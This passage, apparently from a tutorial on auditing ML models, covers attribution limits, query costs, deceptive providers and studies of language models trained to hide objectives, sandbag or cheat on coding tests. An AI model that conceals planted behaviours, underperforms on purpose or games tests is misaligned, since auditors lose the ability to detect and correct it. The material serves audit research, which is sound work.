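Models A and B have the same attribution, but a raise has opposite effects in the two models. Models A and C behave identically at incomes of 20 and above, yet income gets an attribution of +0.3 in one and 0 in the other. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the applicant wants to know about incomes near 30.

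The theorem generalises this example. An investigator picks two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and tries to tell from the attribution which of them the model has. Let $p_1$ be the lowest chance of a right answer over all models with the first behaviour, and $p_2$ the same for the second. Then

$$p_1+p_2\le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin without consulting the model achieves exactly 1. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to vary between the two. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do give the right direction.

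Since this is again a worst case, attributions might still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would increase the output or whether the feature had much effect nearby. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

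Asking the model directly works better. One query at an income of 40 shows whether a raise of 10 thousand would help. To find out whether any raise up to that size matters, the investigator needs a limit on how fast the score can change. In the loan API, the score never changes by more than 0.025 per thousand of income. If some raise changes the score by at least 0.05, the score must therefore differ from its original value over a range of about 4 thousand around that point. Each random query between 30 and 40 has a 40% chance of landing in this range, so five queries detect the effect with probability

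$$1-(1-0.4)^5\approx 0.92 .$$

If the largest effect is at the very end of the range, only half of those 4 thousand count, and 11 queries are enough for 91%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. In their example with ten features, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries, or $20. Queries can't confirm the limit on how fast the output changes, just as they can't confirm monotonicity. The approved customer number would violate that limit.

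### Different workings behind the same answers

Querying every possible input doesn't reveal how a model computes its answers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes two classifiers that use three medical tests to decide whether a patient is pregnant. One calculates the probability of pregnancy from the results and answers yes if it is at least 90%. The other checks the tests one after another along a branching diagram, without calculating a probability. They give the same answer for all eight combinations of results, so someone with label-only access could query all eight and still not know which classifier was behind the API.

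With score access, queries could distinguish these two programs if the first returned its probability. But a third program could look up the eight probabilities in a table, and no query could distinguish it from the first. An evolved formula that matches a model on every input therefore correctly describes the model's outputs, but is only a hypothesis about how the model computes them.

The difference may not matter to an applicant, since the two classifiers would give them the same answer. It matters to someone predicting what will happen after the provider changes part of the model. Adjusting one probability in the first pregnancy classifier could alter several answers, while changing one entry in the table would alter only one.

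### Invented reasons

Many services explain their own decisions, and a provider can lie. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. The provider uses a model that relies on a forbidden feature to decide about a person. It then builds a substitute model that ignores this feature but reaches the same decision for that person, and explains the substitute instead.

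A single explanation can't expose a substitute model, because some substitute always fits one decision. In one example, a club refuses people in disguise if they are over 60. A disguised 62-year-old is refused and told that the club doesn't admit people in disguise. A disguised 49-year-old gets in and is told that the club does admit them. Each explanation is plausible alone, but the two contradict each other.

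Two people can expose the provider by comparing answers if they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a forbidden feature affects any decision. But the two people have to know all the permitted features, because a difference in one they overlooked could explain the result. They also have to rule out random variation and a change of model between the decisions. If the explanation states a general rule, such as "we refuse everyone with a debt above 10 thousand", one approved applicant with a higher debt refutes it, and no matching pair is needed. A vague reason such as "debt was a factor" is much harder to contradict.

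Most pairs of applicants who differ only in a forbidden feature reveal nothing, because the feature usually changes only close decisions. Suppose the lender secretly subtracts 10 from income − 2·debt + 2·years for applicants over 60. Among applicants drawn evenly from the full ranges, this changes the decision for only 7.7%. An auditor who sends random pairs that differ only in age needs 38 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting the penalty. A search can do better by first finding a younger applicant who is barely approved and then raising the age above 60.

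Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare the revealing pairs are with 30 neural networks trained on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. When they replaced a customer's age, employment, sex, marital status and foreigner status with another customer's, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases. When they replaced only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%. At these rates, a 99% chance of finding a revealing pair takes about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. The article gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. Finding no such pair makes large-scale discrimination unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the provider is honest.

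A provider that recognises an audit can also change its decisions during it. It could return the model's answer to a different input, a trick that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) investigates. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 queries split equally between two groups, altering just two answers can hide an excess disparity of one percentage point.

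The auditor can repeat some of the queries through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. Repeating 40 of the 400 queries gives a 19% chance of including at least one of the two altered answers, and reaching a 95% chance requires repeating 311. Without a second route to the model, the auditor can rely only on prior knowledge of which answers are likely, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). In that case, a provider whose false answers look likely will pass the audit.

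Cryptography can prevent some of this. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to one model and proves that it computed each explanation correctly from that model, without revealing the weights. This would stop a provider from inventing a new substitute for every customer, but not from committing to a model trained to make biased decisions and yield harmless-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require a further proof of how the provider trained the model.

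## What access to the inside adds

If queries can't establish what an investigator needs to know, the investigator has to ask the provider for more than an API. Wider access takes time to arrange and creates security risks, so investigators should request only the access their claim requires. They can show that a particular change gets an applicant approved without seeing the model's weights, but they may need the training data to trace a bias to its source.

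### Levels of access

| Access | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Labels | Check which decision an input gets |
| Scores | Measure how close an input is to a different decision, and which changes bring it closer |
| Gradients and activations | Compute the slopes for all inputs at once, and examine the model's intermediate values |
| Weights, with permission to fine-tune | Alter the model or train it further, and observe the effect |
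| Training data and documents | Trace a behaviour to the examples or decisions behind it |

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Each level from labels to weights includes the ones above it. Training data and documents are separate because someone can read them without being able to query the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access similarly and adds that outside assessors often get only an API, at the developer's discretion.

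Gradients mainly reduce the computation a search needs. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, measuring every slope with pairs of queries takes 301,056 queries, or $301 at the assumed price of $0.001 a call. With inside access, one backward pass computes all the slopes using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The search still needs a sensible objective, since following gradients can produce fooling images just as evolution does.

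Researchers often use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for increasing levels of access to a model, but they draw the lines differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator can also choose what the training rewards. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do with the model rather than rely on these terms.

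Auditors can have inside access without receiving the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any computation they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the model. The auditors could first test their code on a mock model. Time can also be limited. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

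### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are relevant, and their guesses are unlikely to include the trigger for a rare failure. Queries also test the whole service together. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a separate filter that blocked the request first. Unless auditors can test the two separately, they can't tell the developer which one to fix.

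With inside access, auditors can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model to reveal harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training, so auditors who rely on ordinary queries can underestimate what someone could do with a leaked model.

Casper and colleagues also argue that inside access can provide evidence that a failure *won't* happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model panders to users' politics. One example would confirm this, but finding none would prove little. If no classifier could work out from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for pandering. This argument is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because a capable language model almost certainly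 represents what a user has just told it, whether or not it acts on that information. A classifier may also fail because it is too simple to extract the information.

The case for gradients is weaker when the input is text. Words are discrete, so a search can't follow a gradient by changing a word slightly, as it can with a pixel. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive, including evolutionary ones. People with only an API can also use gradients from another model. Attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

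### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that queries aren't always enough, but argue that every auditor should at least have query access. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will use.

Documents can still reveal important choices. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An auditor who read the formula might have questioned that choice, but would have had to observe the system to find out how much it mattered.

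The same queries can also test models with different designs, and the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. But Cen and Alur overstate the case when they describe the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a provider that recognises an audit can change its answers. They leave this problem to future work.

To decide whether an audit needs more than queries, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. Suppose the law lets a lender's approval rates for two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, differ by at most 5 percentage points. A model *f* complies if

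$$g(f)=\big|P(f\text{ approves}\mid G_1)-P(f\text{ approves}\mid G_2)\big|-0.05\le 0 .$$

An auditor sends 1,000 realistic applications from each group, and the model approves 42% from one group and 34% from the other. The gap of 8 points has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 5 points or less. Because the evidence doesn't establish whether the gap is small enough, the lender passes if the law presumes that lenders comply and fails if it presumes that they don't. The presumption also determines who benefits from disclosure, since a lender presumed compliant has no reason to volunteer more evidence.

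If the rates stayed the same with 4,000 applications per group, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points, and the auditor could reject the hypothesis of compliance at the usual 5% level. The 8,000 queries would cost $8, and the auditor wouldn't need the weights. Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns outcomes, so queries appear to be enough if the auditor has a suitable set of applicants, though a law that depended on the developer's intentions would require other evidence.

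The two papers are compatible, because query access can be necessary without being sufficient. Experiments can show how much the additional access helps.

### When the weights added almost nothing

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra small neural networks that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers could build a known relationship into the data, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes 6. Astra could run code on the network's weights in some runs and only on its predictions in others. It recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with predictions alone.

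The researchers also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and in all three without them. Running code helped much more than having the weights. When Astra had to read the weights without running code, it recovered every relationship in networks with 353 weights, but in networks with 3,457 weights it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one of three runs.

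Repairing the biased network did require the weights, and it was Astra's worst task. Even with code, its repairs changed the predictions for other patients more than a short script did.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) then used models trained on records from a real stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of age, and gave Astra only the predictions. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24. For two neural networks without planted flaws, Astra also wrote surrogates with and without access to the weights. The surrogates' fidelity (R²) was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

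Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. An investigator can run such checks with more queries, but needs patient data to check whether a relationship in the model is true of patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Of the listed relationships that also held in the training data, 33% held in the later patients. The training records were therefore much more useful for this question than the weights had been for describing the networks.

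These results favour queries partly because the queries were free and the models had at most 25 inputs. Astra could test thousands of invented patients in a single call to its tool. With a paid API and an image as input, it would matter much more that gradients reduce the number of queries needed.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Large language models are a harder test because an auditor may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) says the researchers trained the model with an exploitable *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. The hidden objective was to please reward models. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One successful technique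 used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into labelled features. The exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams using a mixture of techniques are too few to measure what each kind of access contributed.

People also can't audit a model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Their benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using different training methods, making 56 models. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

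Three of the query-based tools change how the conversation starts. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer. *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message. *Text completion* gives it plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The investigator could write the prompts for these tools itself or have another language model generate a varied batch.

| Tools | Success rate |
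|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The tool in the last row was the worst of the five inside tools. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Other inside tools helped with some behaviours. One group of models criticised AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, in 14. Prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each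 succeeded in 15.

The investigator sometimes missed the right answer even when it had a useful clue. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders detected features related to competitive programming in one of these models, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. Some of the generated prompts' advantage probably came from doing work the investigator had neglected, so a more capable investigator might get more from the other tools.

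The benchmark also doesn't show that an ordinary chat API is enough, because the most successful tools need control over the prompt's format, which many commercial services don't allow. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would be closer to the 35.5% result, and might gain more by asking for that control than by asking for activations. Even the 58% result overstates what an auditor would achieve in practice, because a real auditor with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right.

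### How the behaviour got there

The training method changed the results as much as the tools did. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two of the four copies on documents that described it and the other two on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all four not to reveal the behaviour, using either examples of answers that kept it hidden or a stricter method that also penalised answers that revealed it.

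Models trained on documents and discreet answers were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51% across all tools. On these models, the five inside tools averaged 47% and ordinary chat averaged 40%. Models trained on conversations with the stricter method were the hardest to audit, with an average of 22%. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and the inside tools averaged almost four points below it.

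Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how the way a model learns a habit affects how easily the habit is detected. They trained harmless habits into 61 small language models, such as mentioning submarines in discussions of the military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Four tools that look inside the model still varied widely in how well they detected a habit. Habits were often harder to detect when they had been part of the model's original training than when the researchers added them afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect when the model had learned them from another model's answers.

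How well queries work also depends on how the model was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that models that more readily stated their planted bias were also easier to audit through queries, with a correlation of 0.79. A high success rate at finding planted behaviours may therefore partly reflect a training method that made them easy to find.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, looked for models that performed below their true ability on tests. Queries could not reliably expose a model that had learned to imitate a weaker one. Activations gave better clues but also false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

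### Finding a behaviour and explaining its cause

Tools that read activations may suit planted behaviours because the planted idea can appear in the activations even when nothing in the conversation refers to it. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. Natural behaviours usually depend on something already in the prompt, so there is no such concept to find. This may be why these tools didn't help in the prediction test described earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it an open challenge to make such tools clearly useful to AI investigators.

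Some causes of a model's behaviour lie outside the model. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. A tool with access to the model's internals suggested that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Queries can establish when the model switches language, but checking this explanation requires the training data.

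None of these audits used classical evolutionary search. A person or a language model chose most of the queries, so the results don't show how much gradients would improve an evolutionary search. In the search for facial expressions described earlier, evolution beat a gradient method, but it only had to adjust a generator's latent code rather than every pixel. Gradients could help much more in a search over raw pixels.

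### Choosing the least access that is enough

An investigator can first decide exactly what they want to claim, then ask the provider for the least access that could support it. If the provider refuses, a weaker claim may still be useful. For example, the investigator can use queries to show that deleting a sentence changes an answer, without seeing how the model processes that sentence.

| Claim | Least access | Other evidence needed |
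|---|---|---|
| This change alters the decision for this applicant | Labels | A repeat of the deciding query, or many repeats if answers vary |
| A small increase in this input raises the score here | Scores | Queries on both sides of the current value |
| This rule matches the model on 99% of applicants, or one group gets fewer approvals | Labels | Fresh inputs from a stated and realistic population |
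| The model uses a particular internal concept to reach its answer | Activations, with permission to change them | A test showing that changing the concept changes the answer as predicted |
| A little more training would bring out a hidden ability | Permission to fine-tune | The same training on a comparison model that lacks the ability |
| Particular training examples caused this behaviour | Training data and the ability to retrain | A model trained without those examples |
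| The developer knew about a problem | Internal documents | Dates showing when the developer found out |
| A relationship in the model also holds for real people | Scores and data on real outcomes | People whose records the developer didn't use for training |
| The model has no backdoor | No level guarantees this | A trustworthy account of how the developer built the model, since some backdoors can stay hidden even from someone with the weights and training data |
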